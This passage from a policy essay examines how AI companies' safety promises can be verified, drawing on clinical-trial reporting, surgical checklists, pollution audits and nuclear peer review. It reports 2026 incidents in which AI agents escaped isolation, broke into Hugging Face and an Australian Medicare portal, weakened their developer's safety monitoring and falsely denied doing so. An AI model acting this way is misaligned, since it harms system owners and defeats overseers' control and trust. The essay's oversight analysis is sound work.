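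OpenAI's own framework had a similar gap at its highest level, the Critical threshold. It did not specify the safeguards that a model at this threshold needs, which OpenAI was supposed to add before any model reached it. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not updated the document since April 2025, despite promising to review it at least once a year. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the threshold in cybersecurity, so it had to devise the safeguards when it already had the model.

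A well-understood safeguard can fail if nobody checks that it is switched on. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests because someone had mistakenly left the test environments connected to the internet. Not For Private Gain mentions a similar accident at Meta. Isolating a computer from the internet is an old technique, so the missing capacity was probably routine verification.

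### Who can delay a release

In July's events at OpenAI, people noticed several warning signs but did not stop the models. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the sequence from the company's disclosures. In May a team saw that AI agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June staff connected suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company repaired it and resumed the evaluations three days later. Meanwhile, the monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations. This looks more like poor judgement and scattered responsibility than a plan to evade the rules, though the public record does not show whether anyone wanted to stop the work and was overruled.

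In a second incident, OpenAI was slow to act even after it detected the problem. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how an agent in training got around its isolation on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that it expected teams to pause an activity if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert was top-priority, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours. The company had the money, the staff and a working detector, so the delay must have come from the technical means of stopping the work or from uncertainty about whether to use them.

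OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, partly addresses both problems. As 日本時事新聞 summarises it, a central control system can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher who wrote the program didn't include a way to stop it. A model must also pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. But somebody must still give the order to cut off a model, so the system does little for an employee who suspects a problem but doesn't dare to halt an expensive training run.

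The committee has more formal power than the advisory group. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a commitment that the committee, part of the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, could require safety measures and halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. He said its requests for more data had held up a release on other occasions. This is the best public evidence that someone at a leading AI company can delay a launch for safety reasons. Kolter did not say how long the delays lasted or what they cost the company, so we can't tell how the committee would fare in a serious conflict.

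The committee may also lack the staff to use its power well. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have any staff of their own to oversee the company. As of September, Kolter was the only director who sat on the non-profit's board but not on the company's, although the agreements required a second one within a year of the restructuring. The group opposed the restructuring, so it is not neutral, and the committee may have help that OpenAI has not made public. If it does not, it depends on the company's employees to tell it about problems early enough to delay a launch.

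### Unable or unwilling

Unlike a poor country without laboratories, the leading AI companies spend billions on computing, so when one of them says it lacked the means to carry out a safety test, people suspect that it preferred to spend the money elsewhere. This suspicion is usually fair when the missing resource is money. After July, OpenAI extended its monitoring within weeks, at the 20% overhead, to every training run and evaluation in which its stronger models use tools, so it could evidently have afforded to do so earlier. OpenAI says it had concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous. If so, the gap was a misjudgement of risk rather than an attempt to save money.

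Inability is often a better excuse for lacking methods to analyse risk than for lacking governance measures. If a competitor with similar or smaller resources already does something, inability is an unlikely reason for not doing it. Stelling and colleagues compare companies' written commitments and find that the best existing passages together would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. They suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while some methods for analysing AI risk are still in development. A company without a named risk officer therefore has a weaker excuse than one without a good test for autonomy.

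A company's claim that it lacks capacity is also more credible if it comes before a release than if it first appears after critics have discovered the omission. Many governments asked for more time under the health regulations, and a company that foresees a shortage can likewise announce in advance which test it cannot run and what it would need. Outsiders can also check the claim by offering help. If a government institute offers to run the missing test for free and the company declines without a good security reason, lack of capacity was not the obstacle.

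The objection is strongest when a company releases a model it could not test. The company can delay the release until it is able to run the test, whereas a government cannot postpone an epidemic until its laboratories are ready. Lack of capacity may therefore explain why the company did not test the model, but not why it released it. Unless the company has another justification, such as evidence that the model is too weak to be dangerous, it has decided that the release mattered more than the promise.

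Outsiders would need records to tell with any confidence whether a company could not comply or chose not to. Budgets and staff numbers for safety work would help, but a company can employ many safety researchers and still ignore the few who check releases. A more revealing record would be a dated log of every request by safety staff for more time, people or computing power, with the answer and the name of whoever gave it. Approved requests and unfilled vacancies would suggest that the company was trying and could not keep up, while repeated refusals shortly before launches would suggest that it could have complied and chose not to.

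## What self-reporting reveals and what it leaves out

An organisation usually knows best whether it has kept a safety promise, so many laws and treaties require it to report on itself. Reporting can improve conduct even if nobody punishes a bad report. To report, the organisation has to collect data, and it may find problems it had not noticed. It also has to give somebody the job, and that person may press colleagues to carry out the rest of the duty, as the national ozone offices did under the Montreal Protocol. If the report is public, critics can quote it against the organisation.

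Reporting fails if the organisation files no report, files too late for anyone to act, or ticks a box for work it did not do. Outsiders can notice a missing or late report if they know when it was due. A falsely ticked box is harder to catch because the form looks the same whether or not anybody did the work.

### When it pays to report a breach

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when a rule-breaker would choose to report itself. In their model, an organisation that has broken a rule can admit it and pay a penalty r. If it keeps quiet, an inspector examines it with probability p, and it then pays a penalty s. An organisation that cares only about its average cost will report when

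r ≤ p × s

With a 10% chance of detection and a $1 million penalty for concealment, the expected penalty is $100,000, so the organisation reports itself only if doing so costs no more than that.

Kaplow and Shavell treat the cost of reporting a violation as a fine, but an organisation will also count the lawsuits, lost customers and staff time that a report may bring. With a 10% chance of detection and a $1 million penalty, reporting makes financial sense only if it costs no more than $100,000 in total. If it costs $300,000, the regulator needs to raise the chance of detection to 30% or the penalty to $3 million to get the same report. If it costs more than $1 million, no amount of inspection is enough without a larger penalty, because the chance of detection cannot exceed 100%. Inaccurate inspections also weaken the incentive, since inspectors who miss half of the violations they examine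 would cut the 10% chance of detection to 5% and the $100,000 limit to $50,000.

Self-reporting saves work because the regulator does not have to inspect companies that confess. Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies have broken a rule and the regulator inspects one company in ten. Without self-reporting, it makes 100 inspections. If the 200 confess, it can inspect 80 of the remaining 800, and a violator that stays silent still faces a one-in-ten chance of inspection.

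The discount for confessing can be too generous. If the penalty after confession is only $20,000, a company that would gain $50,000 from a violation can commit it, report it and still profit. If that penalty were $100,000, the company would obey the rule. Kaplow and Shavell therefore recommend setting the penalty for confession equal to, or just below, the expected penalty for silence. But they thought regulators usually offered too small a discount. The US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, which reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own violations, is based on similar reasoning.

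Some organisations will not report violations even if the incentive is right on average. They may underestimate the risk of detection, or know that their violation would be unusually hard to find. A factory's managers may not know that a chemical they use is on the regulated list, so they cannot report the breach. The model also represents each organisation as a single person. In a real company, the engineer who notices a breach may have to persuade a manager who would be blamed for it.

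### Clinical trials

Since 2007, American law has required the sponsors of certain clinical trials to post their results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov. The sponsor, which is the company, university or agency in charge of the trial, has one year from collecting the last data on the trial's main outcome. People disagreed about which trials the law covered until a detailed federal rule took effect in 2017. Sponsors must also register each trial on the site, so outsiders can see which results are overdue. This makes the law a good test of whether organisations report when a failure to do so is easy to detect.

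DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined all 4,209 trials they could identify whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported 40.9% of them on time and 63.8% at any time, which left 1,523 trials without results. The share reported on time had not improved since July 2018. The median time to report was 424 days, about two months more than the law allows.

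More experienced sponsors were more likely to report on time. Other things being equal, the quarter of sponsors with the most registered trials had nearly 12 times the odds of the quarter with the fewest. Companies had about three times the odds of universities and hospitals. Capacity seems to matter, since a large drug company can employ people whose main job is to file results. But the US government's own trials had the worst record of any group, at 31.4% on time, which a lack of resources doesn't explain well.

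DeVito and colleagues did not count results that sponsors published only in journals, because the law requires sponsors to post them on the registry's website. They also did not assess the quality of the posted results. They excluded trials when the registry left it unclear whether the law covered them, so they probably did not overstate the number of breaches.

The FDA could fine a sponsor more than $10,000 for each day of delay. The researchers estimated that it could have collected over $4 billion by September 2019, but they found no public record of a fine or any other enforcement under the new rule. In Kaplow and Shavell's inequality, p has to be the chance that an organisation pays if it stays silent, and here that chance was close to zero even though anybody could see the breach. Fines alone gave no sponsor a reason to report. Two in five still reported on time, so many of them must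 have acted out of habit, professional duty or concern for reputation.

### What a letter can do

When a sponsor's results appear to be missing, the FDA first sends a "pre-notice" warning that it will check again after 30 days. Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021), in *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements*, used a freedom of information request to obtain every pre-notice sent between 2013 and April 2021. Only 57 were about missing results, at a time when thousands of trials were in breach, and none went to a federal agency. More than 90% of the recipients had reported by August 2021. Those that responded took a median of about three weeks. The next step is a formal notice of noncompliance, which the FDA makes public. Three sponsors received one, and all three posted their results within a month.

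The FDA chose whom to write to, and some recipients might have reported without a letter, so the 90% overstates the letters' effect. Still, organisations that had already missed a legal deadline are unlikely to have all acted within weeks by coincidence. A randomised trial in the *BMJ* provides better evidence that reminders help. Maruani and colleagues (2014) sent personalised emails about the law to the people responsible for some trials. After six months, 24% of those trials had results on the website, compared with 14% of the trials whose sponsors got no email. Because the emailed trials were chosen at random, selection cannot explain the difference.

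An email from researchers raised reporting by about ten percentage points, while nearly all recipients of an official warning eventually reported. The two groups of trials differed, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with a reminder working better when it carries a threat. The timing of the threat may matter too. Curtin, Wiltshire and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Delays and Enforcement Challenges in FDA Clinical Trial Reporting Oversight*, studied 32 cases and found that sponsors complied sooner when the FDA wrote sooner, and responded faster to formal notices than to pre-notices. The study had few cases and no random assignment, so other differences between the sponsors could explain part of these results.

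The FDA has used these tools a little more since then. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 pre-notices and eight formal notices by April 2026. In July, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page still showed no fine against any of the eight recipients. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October.

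On 30 March 2026 the FDA also tried reminders on a much larger scale, messaging more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. It announced at the same time that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the website. That suggests some improvement on the 36% that DeVito and colleagues found in 2019, but the two figures may not be comparable because, as the law firm King & Spalding points out, the FDA did not disclose which years it had examined. The newer figure also doesn't measure lateness, because a trial reported three years after the deadline counts as reported.

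An academic study found in the spring that half of European drug trials were violating a new transparency law, according to *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026). One national regulator admitted that it could not tell which results were overdue. After 20 health groups complained, the European Medicines Agency began publishing the share of missing results, which is now below 10%. Its registry reminds sponsors before, on and after the due date, and it keeps national regulators informed about overdue trials.

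The rate of violation could be much higher than that 10%, because a sponsor can also break the law by filing late or leaving out required information. Bruckner notes that regulators do not seem to check whether an uploaded document contains everything the law requires, and that earlier research found some documents without basic data on outcomes. As regulators get better at catching sponsors that file nothing, a sponsor that wants to hide a result has more reason to upload an incomplete document.

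### Surgical checklists

The best-known example of work that was reported as complete but may not have been comes from hospitals. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist requires a team to pause at three points in an operation and confirm essentials aloud, such as the patient's identity, allergies and the site of the incision. Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested it in eight hospitals around the world, where deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after it was introduced.

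Ontario required its hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical safety checklist, and they reported using it in nearly all operations. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes for more than 200,000 procedures performed in the three months before and the three months after each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist. The adjusted risk of death was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

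These results are compatible with a modest benefit of up to about a one-fifth fall in the odds of death, and three months may be too short for a team to learn a new routine. But the results rule out anything like the halving of deaths in the original eight hospitals.

Lucian Leape, a Harvard expert on patient safety, suspected that many teams in Ontario had not really used the checklist, according to *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, The Hospitalist's summary of his editorial on the study. Researchers observing operations elsewhere have found large gaps between records and practice. For *Implementing a Surgical Checklist*, Levy and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations at an American children's hospital whose records showed 100% compliance with the checks before the first incision. On average, the teams carried out four of the 13 items, and no team carried out all of them.

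Pickering and colleagues (2013) observed 294 operations in British hospitals. Teams attempted the check before the incision in 87% of operations, but covered all of its information in only 55% of those attempts. They attempted the final check, before the patient leaves the operating room, in 9% of operations. By then the surgeon has finished, people are leaving, and the check delays the next patient.

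Nobody made such observations across Ontario, so these studies make Leape's explanation plausible but don't prove it. Teams may instead have used the checklist properly with little benefit, perhaps because Ontario's hospitals already did most of what it required. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* describes two studies that support Leape's explanation. Van Klei and colleagues (2012) found a 15% drop in adjusted mortality after a hospital introduced the checklist. Patients had better outcomes when their team completed the whole checklist than when it completed only part of it or none. Bliss and colleagues (2012) reported adverse events in 23.6% of earlier operations, 15.9% after team training alone, and 8.2% when trained teams also used a checklist.

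Neither study settles whether completing a checklist improves patients' outcomes. A team trying to save a bleeding patient has less time for a checklist, and the patient is more likely to die whatever the team does, so incomplete checklists and deaths can be correlated even if neither causes the other. The better results in Bliss's study may also be partly due to hospital staff's enthusiasm for trying something new.

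The problem with Ontario's reporting was that hospitals stated only whether they had used the checklist, so a nurse could answer yes after reading it aloud with nobody else in the room. A report that recorded who was present, which items the team discussed and what problems it found would take longer to fill in but would be harder to fake.

### Human rights treaties

Governments that ratify the United Nations Convention against Torture must report on their own conduct within a year and every four years after that. Some of these governments torture people, but even their reports can be useful because each one begins a longer review. Ten independent experts read the report, question the government's representatives in public, and publish recommendations. Human rights groups send the experts "shadow reports" describing what the government left out, and the next review starts with what the government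 did about the previous recommendations.

In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (2019), Creamer and Simmons collected data on these reports and found that repeated reporting and review were associated with less widespread torture. They also looked for signs of how reporting might reduce torture, and found that domestic groups wrote shadow reports, newspapers covered the reviews, and legislators took up torture law and practice. In *The Proof Is in the Process* (2020), they added that officials learn from preparing reports and dealing with the experts, whose recommendations also help to develop the law.

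A government decides whether to submit its report on time, late or never, so a link between reporting and less torture may not mean that reporting reduces torture. A government that already intends to reduce torture has less to fear from a review and more progress to show, so it will probably report more often. A new government might start reporting and stop torturing in the same year for the same reason. Von Stein raised the same doubt about Simmons's earlier work on the IMF treaty.

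Measurement error may bias the results in the opposite direction. Torture happens in secret, and reviews encourage victims and activists to come forward. If reporting exposes more of it, the figures will understate any improvement. The evidence that officials, journalists and activists use the reviews also makes a causal effect more plausible, although it cannot show how large the effect is.

Even if the association is entirely causal, it reflects the combined effect of reporting and outside questioning. It gives little reason to expect much from reports that outsiders never see, such as the yearly self-assessments in the early years of Responsible Care.

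### Late and missing system cards

AI companies report on their models mainly in system cards, but some have released a model before publishing its card, or without one. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool on 2 February 2025 and its system card on 25 February. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. It explained the delay to TechCrunch by saying the release was "experimental". In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

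A three-week delay in publishing a system card comes at a worse time than a delay of years in reporting clinical trial results. Doctors can still use late trial results, but a system card is meant partly to show that a model is safe enough to release. By the time a late card appears, customers may have been using the model for weeks, and critics can no longer ask for another test before the launch.

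The explanations from Google and OpenAI also show why missing cards are harder to count than missing trial results. The trial registry lists each study and its expected completion date, so anyone can work out which results are overdue. AI models have no such registry. A company decides whether a release is experimental, whether an update makes a new model, and whether the model is advanced enough to need a card. Outsiders may not know that a model exists if only the company's staff use it, and OpenAI's disputed safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex were meant for that kind of use. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, which makes it easier to spot a missing report on a public model.

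A company could fill much of the remaining gap with a short public register. The company would enter each model when training ends, along with the dates when its tests are due and when staff or customers may start to use it. The entry would not have to reveal commercial secrets, and anyone could see a blank next to a passed deadline.

System cards can also have the checklist problem. A sentence such as "we tested the model for dangerous cyber abilities" is true whether the company spent an hour or a month on the tests. The card is more informative if it gives the number of attempts, the tools the model could use, the results and any planned tests the company did not finish. Companies report what their models can do much more fully than how they tested them for danger, as the White House scores showed.

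### Which incidents companies must report

A system card describes a model before or around its release, while an incident report covers what went wrong during development or after release. Under SB 53, a large developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will allow only 72 hours to report critical incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

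A short deadline helps only if the incident counts as reportable. SB 53 covers four kinds:

- Somebody steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
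- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold. The law's definitions make this understandable. OpenAI had plainly lost control of the models for a time, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody is known to have died or been injured. The fourth category requires no injury, but it requires deception aimed at the developer, so breaking into another company is not enough.

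The threshold reasonably keeps the regulator from receiving a report every time a model ignores an instruction, which would soon be too many to read. SB 53 also reserves its short deadlines for emergencies. But because most incidents must be reported only if they cause injury, the law leaves out near misses that could help prevent injuries. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, had earlier written a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have accepted it.

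OpenAI itself said in August that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that California must make sure enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. SB 53 lets companies manage their own risks on the justification that the state will learn from what they report, but if the year's most instructive incidents fall below the reporting threshold, the state learns about them from the news instead.

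### What companies have disclosed voluntarily

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies' own announcements. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later it described two more, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News reported that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so, and that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation.

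That false denial comes closer to SB 53's fourth category than the break-in does. But OpenAI would have to report it only if the episode also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI itself first judges whether it did.

After OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its own models between 30 July and 9 September, and Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents. The order of events suggests that one company's disclosure prompted others to check their records, or made it less embarrassing to publish what they had already found. Either way, the lack of disclosures before July was poor evidence that there had been no incidents.

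A company that publishes no incidents isn't necessarily safer than one that publishes 19. It may monitor its agents less closely or not publish what it finds. Readers who compare raw counts will penalize the company that monitors most closely. The counts would be more useful if companies also published how many hours of agent activity they monitored and what share of all activity that was. A company with 20 incidents in ten million monitored hours has a lower rate than one with five incidents in one million.

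Kaplow and Shavell's inequality helps to explain which incidents companies disclose. A 10% chance of a $1 million penalty is an expected loss of $100,000. Admitting to a rogue agent can cost a leading AI company far more than that in lost business and legal risk, so the penalty would not persuade it to report. The company has a much stronger reason to report if the victim may disclose the incident first. A company whose systems an AI agent has entered can find traces of the break-in and announce it, which makes the developer look as if it had tried to hide it. An agent that disables monitoring inside its developer's own network leaves no outside victim, so the developer can keep the incident secret with little risk. OpenAI's decision to publish two such cases is therefore better evidence of candour than its disclosure about Hugging Face.

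### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor and called the incident "completely unacceptable".

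OpenAI took at least nine weeks to tell the Australian government about the breach, counting from the last day of June to the first day of September. During that time, officials could not look for stolen data, repair the weakness the agent had used or warn anyone affected. Other developers can still learn from a report published months later, but the victim needs to know within days.

The two American deadlines might not have helped. New York's law was not yet in force, and a minor breach would probably have fallen below California's threshold. Even a report to California would have gone to state officials rather than to the operator of the Australian health portal. A useful duty would therefore require the developer to notify the owner of the affected system directly, however small the damage appears, and to send a fuller report to a regulator later.

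California's 15-day reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident. If OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach in June, it kept a foreign government uninformed for months. If it didn't learn of the breach until September, it reported promptly, but its monitoring had missed an intrusion into a public health system all summer. A deadline that starts at discovery penalises late reporting but not poor monitoring, and a company can postpone discovery by not looking. A regulator could close this gap by requiring every incident report to state when the incident happened, when an automated system first flagged it and when a person first read the alert.

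## What outside audits and reviews add

An outside auditor can look at records that a company's own report leaves out, such as when an employee first read an alert. But in many industries the company chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports many faults may lose the client to one who reports fewer, so the auditor, like the company, has reason to prefer a lenient report.

### The Gujarat experiment

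The strongest evidence on this conflict of interest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court ruling has required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution control board. The rules look strict on paper. A team may audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board can strike off auditors who file false reports.

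Everyone involved still thought the system produced unreliable figures. Plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees. At such low prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different arrangement during 2009 and 2010. They chose 233 of 473 plants at random for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

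- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings.

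To calculate the bonus, the researchers subtracted the college's reading for each pollutant from the auditor's. They divided the difference by the standard deviation of the colleges' readings, a measure of how widely they vary, so that different pollutants could be combined:

score = (average difference for water + average difference for air) / 2

A score of zero means the auditor and the college agreed, and a negative score means the auditor reported too little pollution. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

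Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants still audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had falsely reported a reading below the legal limit in 29% of audits at these plants. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Auditors' readings rose by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, which closed 50% to 70% of the average gap under the old rules. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time also reported more pollution under the new ones, so the change in incentives explains the result better than a change in which firms did the audits.

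About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, and the dirtiest plants had improved most. The board kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit, so accurate reports exposed the dirtiest plants to the greatest risk. Because the researchers assigned the rules at random, selection effects cannot explain the difference, though they might explain the results in the studies of Responsible Care.

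The experiment tested all four parts together, so it cannot show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody repeats the readings, a plant can bribe even an auditor it did not choose. If plants still choose their auditors, one known for leniency will keep getting work even if a college occasionally checks the readings. The new rules also cost more than the old system, under which plants reported paying only 24,000 rupees on average. Under both the old and new rules, about three plants in ten filed no audit.

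*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) found a similar pattern in nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories that supply global brands. Auditors recorded fewer violations when the factory, rather than the brand, paid for the audit, and when one of them had inspected the same factory before. Teams with less training or experience also recorded fewer, as did all-male teams.

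Nobody assigned these auditors at random, and a brand may be more willing to pay for an audit of a factory it already suspects. A longer list of violations is also not always more accurate. The finding about payment is still credible because it matches the experiment's result. The finding about repeat visits is a reason to send different auditors each time, even if the same firm keeps the contract.

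### Inspection by peers

American nuclear operators found a different way to make inspectors strict. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The title of Joseph Rees's book about the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the operators' belief that another bad accident at any plant could ruin them all.

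The institute's teams include experienced staff from other operators. They spend about two weeks at a plant, watch the crews at work and grade the plant's performance. The grades are not public, but the institute's president presented them to the assembled chief executives, so the head of a badly run company had to face peers who knew how badly it was run. The operators' joint insurer also considers the grades. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, backs up this system with its own inspections and can close a plant.

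Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the regulator mattered. The institute had criticised the plant for years with little result. In 1987 the commission shut it down after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the company's board a scathing letter about its management, and the top executives soon left.

Emergency shutdowns of American reactors became much rarer during the 1980s. It is hard to tell how much the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations contributed to this, because every operator belonged to it and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was tightening its own rules at the same time.

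Responsible Care moved towards outside inspection when the chemical association made certification compulsory. Each company hires its own auditor, so the conflict of interest that corrupted Gujarat's audits remains. The auditor also certifies the company's system for managing safety and pollution, not the amount it emits. No regulator closes a plant for losing its certificate.

The pollution studies by King and Lenox and by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger end in 1996 and 2001, so they cannot show whether compulsory certification helped. The closest evidence concerns ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that also relies on outside auditors and sets no emission limits. Chemical companies can obtain a certificate that combines it with Responsible Care. In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities and found that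 certified ones reduced their emissions more than the others. They tried to correct for the fact that facilities chose whether to seek certification, but as with Responsible Care, such corrections depend on assumptions that nobody can fully test. Certification may therefore have improved Responsible Care somewhat, though probably less than the nuclear institute's combination of pressure from peers, an insurer and a regulator would have.

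AI companies would struggle to copy the nuclear institute. Most nuclear operators in the 1980s were regional monopolies, so an engineer who inspected another company's plant was not visiting a competitor. An Anthropic engineer who inspected OpenAI's training systems would learn commercial secrets, and both companies might also worry about competition law. The AI industry therefore has to rely more on inspectors from outside it.

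### How a review of an AI company would run

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sets out how outsiders could check whether a company follows its own framework. The paper distinguishes this compliance review from an adequacy review, an assessment of whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risk. When the paper was written, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission compliance reviews.

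Proponents of compliance reviews expect them to raise compliance because research in other fields has found that employees work better when they expect an audit, and that some tell auditors about problems they have kept from senior management. A review would also give a company's board information that it might not get from the executives. Competitors would benefit too, since Meta and OpenAI define acceptable risk partly by what other companies have released and could use evidence of whether those companies are keeping their promises. These arguments are plausible, but none of the research behind them measured the effect of a compliance review at an AI company.

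Homewood and colleagues describe versions of a review that differ greatly in strength. The table shows the least and most demanding.

| Question | Least demanding | Most demanding |
|---|---|---|
| Who conducts the review? | One of the four largest accounting firms | One of those firms with experts on the risks |
| What can they examine? | Documents on how the company is organised | Also internal procedures, staff interviews and technical systems |
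| How do they judge compliance? | Against the framework as written | Against a detailed list of checks based on it |
| What does the public learn? | That a review took place | A summary of the findings |
| What follows a failure? | No delay | Certain actions wait until key areas comply |
| How often? | No fixed schedule | Every 12 months |

The least demanding kind of audit would be worth very little. Accountants could complete it by reading a company's organisation chart, without discovering that the company skips half its tests. The public would learn only that an audit had taken place.

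A hypothetical case shows how a stronger review might work. A company is bound by the earlier example rule that only 50 employees may use a model with dangerous cyber abilities until its monitor passes an outside test. The company hires an accounting firm and a group that tests AI models. Their contract specifies which records they may see and what they may publish.

To check whether the company kept its promise, the reviewers need to know which models it classed as dangerous, how many employees used each one and when, who ran the test, and what the result was. They use the organisation chart to identify who was responsible. According to the tester's report, dated 20 March, the monitor stopped 193 of 200 forbidden actions, three more than required. But the access log shows that 400 employees had been using the model since 10 March. The company broke its promise because it met the standard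 ten days late, though its system card could truthfully report a successful test.

Next, the reviewers interview the release manager and the testers separately to find out whether anyone knew about the early access and whether anyone objected. The company corrects factual errors in the draft and asks the reviewers to leave out details that would help an attacker. The board receives the full findings, and the public receives a summary. Under the most demanding version, the company may also have to hold back its next model until it has changed its procedure. A year later, the reviewers check whether the new procedure works.

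Reviews can create security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at publicly traded companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access customer data at the bank Capital One. A company can reduce these risks by vetting the reviewers, recording every file they open and keeping sensitive documents in a supervised room. In the invented case, the reviewers needed access logs and a test report but not the model's weights.

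### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The reviews that AI companies have allowed differ from this plan. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models that work against their developers' intentions, was unlikely. It claimed, among other things, that its models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that they were very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment throughout their behaviour, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from milder misalignment.

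In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any passage. It redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions while the company checked the text.

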